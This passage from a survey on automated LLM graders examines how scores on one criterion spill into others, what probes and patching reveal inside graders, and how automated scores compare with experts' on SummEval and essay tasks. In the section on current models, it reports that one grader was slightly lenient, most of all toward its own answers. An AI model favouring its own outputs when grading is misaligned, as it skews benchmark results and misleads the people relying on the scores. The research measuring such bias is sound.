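Telling the grader to consider only the given criterion produced small, unstable improvements. The researchers also had graders list the relevant faults before scoring, check their own evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Each method helped somewhat, but none worked well in all cases.

### What the damage tests leave open

The most serious weakness is the human check. The 40 annotators made 23,040 judgments, but only on damaged versions of four texts. Four texts are enough to show that a definition confuses people, but too few to confirm that 1,000 texts were damaged only in the intended way.

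GPT-4 produced 14 of the 18 kinds of damage, wrote or revised 800 of the 1,000 originals, and then served as one of the graders. Some of its edits were heavier than their labels suggest. In the published example of contradicted facts, the edit to a summary about buying a tablet changes how sure the buyer is about the brand, which brand the friend recommends, and when the two will talk. Swapping two sentences is a much milder fault. A larger fall in score for one kind of damage than for another may therefore reflect how severe the damage was. This problem does not affect comparisons along a row of the table, where the text is the same and only the criterion changes.

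The annotators also had an easier task than the graders. They saw both versions side by side, which makes a missing sentence obvious, and only had to say which was worse. The graders scored one version at a time on a five-point scale, and a summary that leaves out one minor point might still deserve a 5. The 0.11 drop in score for a deleted sentence is therefore weak evidence that the graders overlook omissions, although they had the source text and could have compared the summary with it.

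Some spillover between criteria is legitimate, since false statements inform a reader less and garbled sentences are harder to understand. But a loss of 2.80 fluency points for a summary that recommends the wrong brand in correct English is much harder to defend, and the annotators agreed that this kind of error should not affect fluency.

The texts were in English and at most a few hundred words long, and nearly all had a source to check against, which most open-ended answers lack. But GPT-4 made a similar mistake on open-ended answers in Wu and Aji's experiment, where it rated the language lower as the factual errors got worse.

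### Tests with newer graders

Newer studies cover parts of the 2024 experiment. In *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 insert different numbers of errors into summaries and chatbot replies, then asked 16 language models to grade the results. GPT-4o's scores matched the intended quality levels with a weighted kappa of 0.60 to 0.74 on the four SummEval criteria. This extends the directional test by showing that newer graders can detect damage and roughly how severe it is. The study does not show whether an error aimed at one criterion also lowers the scores for others. The researchers also relied on a language model to assign the quality levels, by having it compare each text with examples of known quality.

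Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven graders, but only for one criterion, whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method "may improve predictions for this river basin". Changing "this river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Either edit should change the grader's verdict, while reformatting the sentence or making it more formal should not. Three annotators, who did not know which version was edited, decided which edits changed how much was claimed.

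On average, the graders changed their verdict after 31.9% of the edits that mattered and 5.5% of those that didn't. They detected 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new field, but only 21.0% of those that removed a cautious word. A grader that hardly reacts to such edits will look reliable in tests that measure only stability.

Part of the low figure comes from the method. The researchers used a cut-off to turn the graders' scores into verdicts, and compared graders at a stability of at least 90%. A grader could therefore lower its score for an exaggerated claim without changing its verdict. Harmless edits are also an easier test of invariance than edits that damage another criterion. A grader asked about accuracy might wrongly penalise a spelling mistake in an accurate sentence, but reformatting the sentence adds no fault to penalise.

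Another way to test a grader is to keep the answer fixed and change the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They took answers from two models, had a third model reverse the meaning of each criterion, and asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to grade each answer under both versions. For example, an answer that passes "gives a dose" should fail "gives no dose". The verdict changed for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from the other, whereas a grader that tossed a coin each time would have changed its verdict half the time.

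Some of the reversed criteria may not have been strict negations. An answer can fail both "recommends rest" and "recommends exercise", so a grader that gives the same verdict for both can be correct. In a companion test, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. The grader gave the expected opposite verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases. The small model therefore had trouble recognizing whether an answer met a criterion, which may partly explain its failure to follow the reversed criteria. Much stronger models may do better on both tests.

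Graders newer than GPT-4 can still fail to separate criteria. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), which tested models including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reports that graders tend to give similar scores for different criteria even when an answer is clearly weaker on some of them. Scoring each criterion independently reduced the problem but took more computation.

None of these studies repeats the full 2024 design, in which answers are deliberately damaged on one criterion and then scored on all the others. The GPT-3.5 results therefore measure the spillover in one old model, and we can't infer from them how large it is in current graders.

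### Evidence from inside the graders

An automated grader's score is the last step of a long calculation. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that holds what the model has computed so far. Each number usually relates to many unrelated concepts, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. These entries are called features, and some correspond to recognizable concepts, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

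Haldar and colleagues used this method on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, while the models scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries. They recorded the hidden state just before each model gave its score. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 had 16,384 features, but only 132 to 152 were ever active for a given criterion. The researchers then selected the features that were active unusually often on summaries with either high or low expert ratings. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma 3 and 44 to 75 for Qwen 3.5. When they randomly shuffled the expert ratings, only about 2 to 6 features qualified.

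If a grader ignored the criterion and always judged overall quality, we might expect the same features to appear for all four criteria. To test this, the researchers split 1,280 summaries in half, selected features separately on each half, and measured what share of the smaller feature set also appeared in the larger one. They repeated this 50 times.

| Overlap between features selected on opposite halves | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
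|---|---|---|
| Same criterion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Different criteria | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Random sets of the same sizes, same criterion | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Random sets of the same sizes, different criteria | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The features depend on the criterion, since feature sets from two halves of the data agree much better when both are for the same criterion than when they are for different criteria. Gemma 3's feature sets for different criteria still overlap more than expected by chance, which fits a mixture of general and criterion-specific signals.

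But this does not prove that the graders applied the criterion in the prompt. The researchers used the experts' ratings on each criterion to select the features for it, and the experts rated different summaries highly on each one. So even a grader whose hidden state was identical under all four prompts would yield four different sets of features. To isolate the effect of the prompt, one could select features with the same expert ratings each time and change only the criterion in the prompt.

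It is also unclear what the features represent. Of Gemma 3's 140 selected features, 113 have automatically written descriptions. The largest identifiable groups concern numbers and computer code, and only a few descriptions relate to judging a text.

#### Predicting expert scores from the hidden state

The researchers next asked whether the hidden state contains information that the stated score leaves out. They trained probes, simple statistical models that predict the experts' rating from the selected features, on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table gives each probe's agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) and how far it exceeds that of the grader's stated score.

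| Criterion | Gemma 3, probe | Gemma 3, lead over stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe | Qwen 3.5, lead over stated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.68 | +0.18 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| Consistency | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.69 | +0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.56 | +0.98 | 0.60 | +0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | +0.06 | 0.59 | +0.07 |

The probes matched the experts better than the stated scores did in every case but one of the eight, Gemma 3 on consistency. Their leads on relevance are small enough to be due to chance. Their very large leads on fluency are possible because the stated fluency scores had negative agreement with the experts.

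The comparison favors the probes, however, because they learned from the experts' ratings and the graders did not. A probe can beat a grader just by learning that experts gave almost every summary a 5 for fluency. To measure this advantage, Haldar and colleagues trained another model only on the probabilities that each grader assigned to the five possible scores. For fluency, this raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. About four fifths of the fluency probe's lead for Gemma 3, and seven tenths for Qwen 3.5, therefore came from correcting the grader's use of the scale. The remaining 0.18 and 0.21 are better evidence that the hidden state held information about fluency that the score did not reflect.

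The probes did not succeed by measuring superficial properties of the text, such as length, punctuation and repeated word pairs. A model that used 13 such properties reached an alpha of at most 0.14. The probes could still have learned to recognize which summarization system wrote a summary, since summaries from the same systems appeared in both training and test data. The system accounted for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. However, in all eight cases, the features selected for one criterion predicted it slightly better than the pooled features for all four criteria did, which is evidence against this explanation.

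The study covers two models of similar size, one set of old news summaries in English and, for the main results, one layer of each model. Its evidence is also correlational. A probe can find information in a hidden state that the grader never uses to produce a score.

#### Changing the hidden state

An intervention can show whether part of the hidden state affects the score. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied two small models trained for grading, Themis and a later version of Prometheus. They used eight kinds of damage, four to readability (such as wrong tenses and spelling mistakes) and four to content (such as swapped names and changed numbers). For each pair of texts, they ran the grader on the damaged summary but replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from the undamaged one. They measured the effect as

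$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}$$

where $X$ is a measure of the grader's preferred score. An effect of 1 means that replacing this one part restored the original result, and 0 means that it made no difference. If the measure is 2 for the damaged summary, 4 for the clean one and 3.5 after the replacement, the effect is 0.75.

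In the early layers of both models, every type of error had an effect at the changed word. The effect of a wrong preposition then spread to the neighboring words, as it would in a check of the surrounding grammar, while the effect of a swapped name or number stayed on the changed word, which fits a comparison with the article. Later processing was similar across error types. In Themis, information about all eight kinds of damage reached the end of the prompt through the same few middle layers (13 to 15 of 32), and the score formed around layer 26.

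This shared route is a plausible explanation for the spillover that Hu and colleagues found. If a spelling mistake and a false date both take this route, the later layers must tell them apart to apply the right criterion. But the experiment that identified the route compared kinds of damage and did not test whether asking for fluency alone would stop a false date from affecting the score. It also left out every pair in which the damage did not change the rating, so it cannot explain why graders miss some faults.

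## How closely automated scores match human scores on each criterion

Researchers usually check an automated grader by comparing its scores with human scores, and the result depends heavily on what they compare. A grader can rank whole models almost exactly as people do but judge individual answers poorly. It can also put answers in the right order while scoring nearly all of them too low.

### Rankings of whole models

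For LLMEval's first edition, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 12 models by star scores and by pairwise comparison, using both human judgments and GPT-4's. The last column of the table converts Kendall's tau into the number of model pairs, out of 66, that the two rankings being compared put in opposite order.

| Rankings compared | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-4, star scoring | 0.949 | 0.839 | 5 |
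| People and GPT-4, pairwise comparison | 0.902 | 0.787 | 7 |
| People's stars and people's pairwise choices | 0.938 | 0.839 | 5 |
| GPT-4's stars and GPT-4's pairwise choices | 0.965 | 0.878 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matches people better with star scoring, but the evidence is a difference of two pairs of models. The two human rankings ordered five pairs differently, so changing how people graded reordered the models about as much as replacing people with GPT-4 did.

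Correlations over a small number of models are imprecise. *FindLink* (2026), which tests language models on assessing scientific connections, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.958 between human and automated scores for 12 systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.854 to 0.989. By the same calculation, the interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.99 for LLMEval's star scoring and roughly 0.68 to 0.97 for its pairwise comparison. These intervals overlap too much to tell which format agrees better with human scores.

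Automated scores can correlate very highly with human scores overall and still be far off for one system. In *FindLink*, human reviewers gave the model Hunyuan-7B an average of 3.48 out of 5, while the automated grader gave it 2.25. The average gap across the 12 systems was 0.35.

### From rankings to single answers

A ranking of models says little about single answers because errors that vary from answer to answer cancel out in the averages. Suppose differences between models make up 10% of the variance in people's scores for single answers. An imaginary grader reproduces those differences exactly, but the other 90% of the variance in its scores is random noise. On single answers, its scores correlate with people's at only 0.10. Averaging over LLMEval's 453 questions shrinks the noise to 0.9/453, or about 0.002, and the correlation between the models' averages becomes

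$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.002} \approx 0.98$$

Researchers therefore report two kinds of correlation, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines as follows. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two graders' scores for the answers of $m$ models to $n$ questions, and let $C$ be any correlation, such as Pearson's. Then

$$r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}), \qquad r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i)$$

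The system-level correlation compares the models' average scores, $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$. The sample-level correlation compares the $m$ answers to each question and averages the results over the questions, so a grader can't raise its correlation just by giving lower scores on harder questions.

The grader that agrees best with people on single answers may not be the best at ranking whole systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked graders on both tasks and found substantially different orders. A developer who wants a leaderboard and a teacher who wants marks for individual pupils may therefore need different graders.

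LLMEval judges a single score by whether it is within one standard deviation of the answer's average rating. GPT-4 also did better than onsite staff by this standard, as 90.8% of its star scores met it, compared with 89.2% of theirs. The lowest rate for any onsite grader was 82.5%, while some members of the public, who compared answers in pairs, never met the standard.

GPT-4's own scores were part of the average it was compared with, so its result, which looks as good as a human's, can overstate how closely it agrees with people. Three onsite graders also scored each answer. If all three gave an answer two stars and GPT-4 gave it three, the average would be 2.25, and GPT-4 would appear to be 0.75 stars from the consensus when it was a full star from every person. Each onsite grader's score was in the average too, so the two rates are roughly comparable, but neither measures how closely GPT-4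 agrees with people alone. A better test would compare GPT-4 with the people's average and each person with the average of the others.

GPT-4's rate for pairwise comparison was only 68.8%. One likely reason is that it called far fewer ties than people did, so it often named a winner where the human average was close to a tie.

### Single summaries, criterion by criterion

SummEval allows the better test because it includes every expert's score for every summary. Haldar and colleagues compared the scores that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 gave all 1,600 summaries with the median of the three experts' scores. To see how well an expert would do, they also compared each expert's scores with the median of the other two experts' scores. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each model and the average alpha for the three experts.

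| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers | One expert against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.02 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.648 | 0.546 | −0.35 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.379 | −0.192 | −0.39 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.472 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.416 |

On relevance, both automated graders agreed with the experts' median more closely than any single expert agreed with the other two. On coherence, Qwen 3.5 did slightly better than the expert who agreed least with the other two. On consistency, SummEval's counterpart to accuracy, all three experts agreed with one another more closely than either grader agreed with their median.

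Each expert is compared with the median of two experts, while the graders are compared with the median of three. The median of two is noisier, which lowers the experts' figures, so Haldar and colleagues call their human benchmark conservative. But the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before they settled their own, which raises their agreement. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so small differences between an expert and a grader in this table mean little.

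### Why the fluency scores disagree

The fluency result has two parts, the order of the summaries and where their scores fall on the scale. The negative figures don't mean that the graders preferred badly written summaries.

The experts gave most summaries the top score for fluency. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored most of them lower. Qwen 3.5 gave the same score as the experts on only 25% of the summaries, and Gemma 3 on only 13%.

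The lower-case text, which the graders' rubric penalized, may be one cause of the low scores. Many summaries also had stray spaces, as in "his team 's 0-0 draw with burnley". Faults that all the summaries share would lower every score without changing the order much, which fits the results. This is still a guess, and testing it would require restoring the capitals and having the graders score the summaries again.

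Such a difference in level makes alpha negative. For example, if experts give nine fluent summaries a 5 and one clumsy summary a 3, while a harsh grader gives the fluent ones a 3 and the clumsy one a 2, alpha is negative even though both score the fluent summaries higher.

| Grader | Nine fluent summaries | One clumsy summary | Tau-b with experts | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 3 | | |
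| Harsh grader | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Harsh grader plus two points | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The harsh grader identifies the clumsy summary, so it ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts. But the average squared difference between its score and the experts' score for the same summary is 3.7, compared with 2.4 between any two scores in the pool. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3.7/2.4, or about −0.56. Adding two points to each of the grader's scores raises alpha to 0.79 without changing the order.

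The real graders also put the answers in partly the same order as the experts did. Haldar and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau-b between the experts' scores and the graders' unrounded scores, and it varied much less across criteria than alpha did.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, tau-b | Gemma 3, alpha | Qwen 3.5, tau-b | Qwen 3.5, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.432 | 0.516 | 0.418 | 0.557 |
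| Consistency | 0.393 | 0.648 | 0.375 | 0.546 |
| Fluency | 0.251 | −0.379 | 0.299 | −0.192 |
| Relevance | 0.438 | 0.472 | 0.408 | 0.509 |

Tau-b is still lowest for fluency, but ties explain much of this. Because 86% of the expert scores are 5, about three quarters of all pairs of summaries have tied expert scores. Unrounded automated scores rarely tie, and tau-b can't reach 1 when only one of the two sets of scores has ties. Its maximum here is the square root of the share of pairs that the experts did not tie, or about 0.5.

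Gemma 3's 0.251 on fluency is therefore half the highest possible value, which means that when the experts scored two summaries differently, Gemma 3 ranked them in the same order about 75% of the time. Qwen 3.5 did so about 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, Gemma 3 matched the experts' order between 74% and 81% of the time on coherence, so it may have ordered summaries by fluency about as well as by coherence.

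Haldar and colleagues also remapped each grader's fluency scores onto the experts' scale without changing their order, and alpha rose to 0.29 for both graders. This confirms that much of the disagreement came from where the scores fell on the scale.

The crowd workers' alpha on fluency was −0.39, almost the same as Gemma 3's, but for a different reason. Their average scores hardly correlated with the experts' (0.05), so they got both the level and the order of the scores wrong.

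### How close could a grader get?

A grader cannot match people perfectly if the people's own scores contain noise. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates the limit for SummEval. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single experts, the average of $k$ experts has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

and even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than $\sqrt{R_k}$. For relevance, $R_1$ is 0.453, so $R_3$ is 0.713 and the limit is 0.845.

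Narayanan had six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, score the summaries. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the experts' average scores and those of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The last column shows the correlation for an imaginary grader that never reads the summaries and gives each one the average expert score of the system that wrote it. Narayanan also reports the share of the variance in the experts' scores that differences between systems explain, and this grader's correlation is the square root of that share.

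| Criterion | Qwen2.5 32B | One expert against the other two | Limit for a perfect grader | Grader that knows only the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The 32B model did as well as a single expert on relevance and far worse on consistency, the same pattern that Haldar and colleagues found. It barely beat the grader that never reads on coherence and consistency, and did worse than that grader on fluency. A correlation of 0.57 over all 1,600 summaries is therefore not enough to show that the model judged them one by one, though these results don't show that it merely recognized the systems either. A stricter test would compare summaries that the same system wrote for different articles.

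The human figures here, both the limit and the column for one expert, are probably also too high because the experts had conferred.

Some studies set the human standard too low instead. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) correlated an automated grader's scores with the average scores of 16 experts, and correlated the experts' scores with one another in all 120 pairs. The grader's correlation with the average was much higher than the typical correlation between two experts. The paper concludes that the grader follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another.

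A grader no better than an average expert would produce the same result. Suppose each expert's score is a shared judgment with a variance of 1 plus personal noise with a variance of 1. Two experts then correlate at 0.5. An automated grader with exactly as much noise correlates with the average of the 16 experts at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\right)}} \approx 0.69$$

The grader looks better than the experts only because it was compared with their average scores, and averaging removed most of the noise. An expert compared with the average of the other 15 would score 0.68. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also found higher agreement between its automated graders and a human majority vote than between pairs of people, and warns that the two figures are not comparable for this reason.

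### Which people?

An automated grader's agreement with human scores also depends on who gave the human scores. Narayanan compared the same Qwen2.5 scores with scores from both SummEval panels. The 32B model's correlation averaged 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers.

A stronger model would probably not close this gap. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for one 64 times its size, while the correlation with the crowd workers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did.

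Each crowd worker's scores correlated with the average of the other four workers' scores at about 0.62, so they were not random. But they did not help tell good summarization systems from bad ones. Differences between the 16 systems explained only about 1% of the variance in the workers' average scores, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Differences between the articles explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause.

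Corrections for noise would not reveal this problem. Both panels' averages are reliable by the usual standards, so a researcher who had only the crowd's scores would conclude that the scores were sound and the grader was useless.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this in a much broader comparison of 11 language models on 20 datasets with human judgments. For judgments on a graded scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. But the expert and non-expert averages came from different datasets, and experts may have rated the harder texts. Narayanan's comparison uses the same texts for both groups, so it is stronger evidence about the raters, though only for one dataset.

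### Severity

Correlations cannot detect a grader's severity. The fluency scores on SummEval are one example of severity. Another is Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian exam essays, which found a 219-point spread among twelve graders, eleven of whom were harsher than the human reference.

Sunkavalli also divided the variance in the essay totals by source. Differences between essays accounted for 57%, and differences in severity between graders for 17%. Another 14% came from graders disagreeing about particular essays, and 8% from a grader giving the same essay different scores on repeated calls. Most of the rest came from differences between essay topics.

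Severity matters most when a score decides an outcome, such as whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human reference scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Nova Lite's average score was 148 points below the reference average.

Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results does not solve this. It made the graders' scores very stable, and nine of the twelve were already consistent enough with a single call. But averaging removes only the noise between calls. If a grader's average error is $b$, its disagreement with people about particular essays has a variance of $V_D$, and the noise between calls has a variance of $V_N$, then the mean squared error after $k$ calls is

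$$b^2 + V_D + \frac{V_N}{k}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points too low on average, and after three calls its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 243 points. The low average accounts for about 60% of the mean squared error of 59,049. The noise variance averaged 1,877 across the graders. If Sonnet's was similar, noise accounts for only about 626 of the mean squared error after three calls, and unlimited calls would lower the typical error only from 243 to 242 points.

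Human scores contain errors too, so Sunkavalli compared the automated graders with a second trained rater on the four sets of English essays. On three sets, the second rater matched the first rater more closely than the best automated grader matched the human scores. On the fourth, one grader, Qwen3 32B, did slightly better than the second rater.

Severity can also vary with the quality of the answer. On the Brazilian essays, the automated graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous rater overrated, and any second score will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli removed this artifact on the English essays by grouping them by one rater's scores and comparing the graders with the other rater.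 The graders still scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low on two of the four sets. A third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite.

A new version of a grader can be harsher or more lenient than the last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. A benchmark that switched graders between two rounds could therefore show progress or decline when the quality of the answers had not changed.

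### Other tasks

Bavaresco and colleagues found that agreement between model and human scores varied widely by task and criterion. GPT-4o, the best model on average, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human scores on graded judgments, ranging from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for solutions to school mathematics problems. On the SummEval summaries its correlation was 0.35, while that of the open model Mixtral 8x22B was 0.54. The two Mixtral models were best at judging coherence and consistency, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were best on verbosity and on whether a sentence is acceptable. All the models were poor at judging how engaging a text is. A single grader may therefore be good for some of a benchmark's criteria and poor for others.

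Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated a human limit by comparing single raters with the combined judgment of all raters. The models usually fell well short of it. In conversations about set topics, for example, GPT-4o reached 0.26 against a limit of 0.56, though on recipes it passed the limit, with 0.78 against 0.65. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is the kind that benchmarks for language models contain.

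Few studies of open-ended answers report results for each criterion. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 and five people score 200 explanations written for five-year-olds. When GPT-3.5 scored one criterion at a time, the Pearson correlations between its scores and the human scores were 0.41 for accuracy, 0.39 for coherence, 0.29 for ease of understanding and 0.26 for the use of analogies. Its overall scores had an average correlation of 0.21 with a single person's scores, compared with 0.40 between two people.

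In the same study, GPT-3.5 gave practically every solution to a set of mathematics problems full marks for logic, whether or not it contained errors. A ceiling effect like this can hide a grader's failure, because the correlation with human scores is undefined if the grader always gives full marks, and a table of correlations would have a gap there.

How much people agree with one another on a criterion partly predicts how closely automated graders will match their scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that automated graders matched people best on completeness and helpfulness, where people also agreed more with one another. This may be because those criteria are more clearly defined or because the answers differ more on them. On university essays, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found almost no agreement between several automated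 graders and human markers on any criterion. The only significant correlation was 0.27, for Claude 3.5 on originality, and it could be due to chance given the number of tests.

### Current models

Most of these studies used graders well behind the best current models. Studies with newer graders report closer agreement with people, at least where the criterion is easy to check. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people judging whether answers were correct agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80, and the best automated graders agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.82. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories and matched human annotators on 90% to 93% of them, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. It was slightly lenient. For each of the four models tested, it reported complete recall 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more often than people did,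 and the gap was largest for its own answers.

Agreement can also be high on fluency if the texts differ enough. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and a human annotator scored the written reasoning of language models on four criteria. The Spearman correlations between their scores were 0.89 for relevance, 0.83 for clarity, 0.81 for fluency and 0.69 for completeness. The differences in fluency were obvious, since some texts were very repetitive and Opus gave 76% of the texts from one training method a fluency score of 2 or lower. Only one person scored the texts, so it is unclear whether other people would have agreed with Opus as closely.

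Completeness was a weak point in the drug discovery study too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall agreement with the human majority, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but on completeness it differed from the majority on seven of 30 questions and was stricter every time. This may be because a model that has detailed knowledge of the subject can identify more things an answer should have mentioned.

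Newer models still differ in how severely they grade. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on rating how positive and how toxic single sentences are. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average score was typically 0.11 points from the human average, but their toxicity scores for individual sentences were usually off by more than half a point. People also agreed less with one another on toxicity. Changing only the rating scale could shift the average by up to 0.93 points. Larger shifts seem possible for open-ended answers, since essays and explanations are far harder to grade than single sentences.

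Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models mark answers to very hard questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. The graders gave the right verdict 96.5% of the time on average. However, when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt agreed on a verdict, the study treated that verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, so an error that nearly all the graders shared would have counted as correct. Some models mainly accepted wrong answers while others mainly rejected right ones, and switching models could change the share of lenient errors by 56 percentage points.

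## Ways to make grading by criterion more dependable

Newer graders still differ in severity and miss some faults, so benchmark designers also change the grading procedure. They can ask for each score separately, correct the scores using a sample that people have graded, or replace the scale with yes-or-no questions.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

The simplest change is to send the answer to the grader once for each criterion, so that the prompt for scoring accuracy doesn't contain the grader's fluency score. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive graders on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual halo, meaning the correlation between criteria that remains after subtracting the predicted scores, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six graders. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory.

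A grader can still form the same general impression each time it reads the answer, as GPT-4 seemed to do in Wu and Aji's experiment.

Reducing halo also doesn't guarantee scores closer to people's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three inexpensive graders on nine sets of texts with human scores, including chatbot replies, chemistry answers and essays by learners of English. The graders scored 5,003 combinations of text and criterion, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one prompt. In the table, a positive change means that the grader matched people more often when it read the whole rubric.

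| Grader | Change in matches with people, all sets | Change without the learners' essays | Verdicts that differed between procedures | Verdicts that differed when the same request was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

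The procedure changed many verdicts, but about as many got better as got worse. Only two of the 27 differences between procedures (three graders on nine sets) stayed significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were on the learners' essays and favored the whole rubric, which raised Luna's matches from 14.1% to 20.0% and Gemini's from 29.8% to 35.9%. Luna and Gemini scored these essays far too low, but graded them a little less harshly with the whole rubric. Luna's average shortfall shrank from 1.28 to 1.05 levels on a five-level scale.

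The two studies are compatible. Separate calls make a grader's errors on different criteria less alike, which helps readers use the profile to find an answer's weak point, but they don't make each error smaller. For Luna and Gemini, separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much.

Using a separate call for each question helped more when the questions were yes-or-no. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B check whether answers followed each part of an instruction. With all the questions in one call, the models leaned heavily toward "yes". Giving each question its own call raised GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.17 to 0.46, and Llama improved by a similar amount.

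The results on essays were mixed. Across 13 criteria from three essay tasks, separate calls brought Llama's scores significantly closer to human scores on 11 criteria and significantly further away on none. For GPT-4o, separate calls did better on six criteria and worse on four.

### When splitting a judgment helps

Separate calls only make sense if a designer has already divided the overall judgment into criteria. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, reports a case where the division helped. The task was to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, so that researchers can rank search systems by the passages they return. A language model scored each passage separately on four criteria:

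- Exactness: how precisely it answers the query.
- Topicality: whether it is about the same subject.
- Coverage: how much of it concerns the query.
- Contextual fit: whether it gives useful background.

A fifth prompt then combined the four scores into one grade. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, the resulting ranking of search systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, the highest in a 2024 competition that included much larger models. The gain over a standard single prompt was greatest for the weakest model, FLAN-T5-large, where Kendall's tau rose from 0.87 to 0.92. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose only from 0.946 to 0.952.

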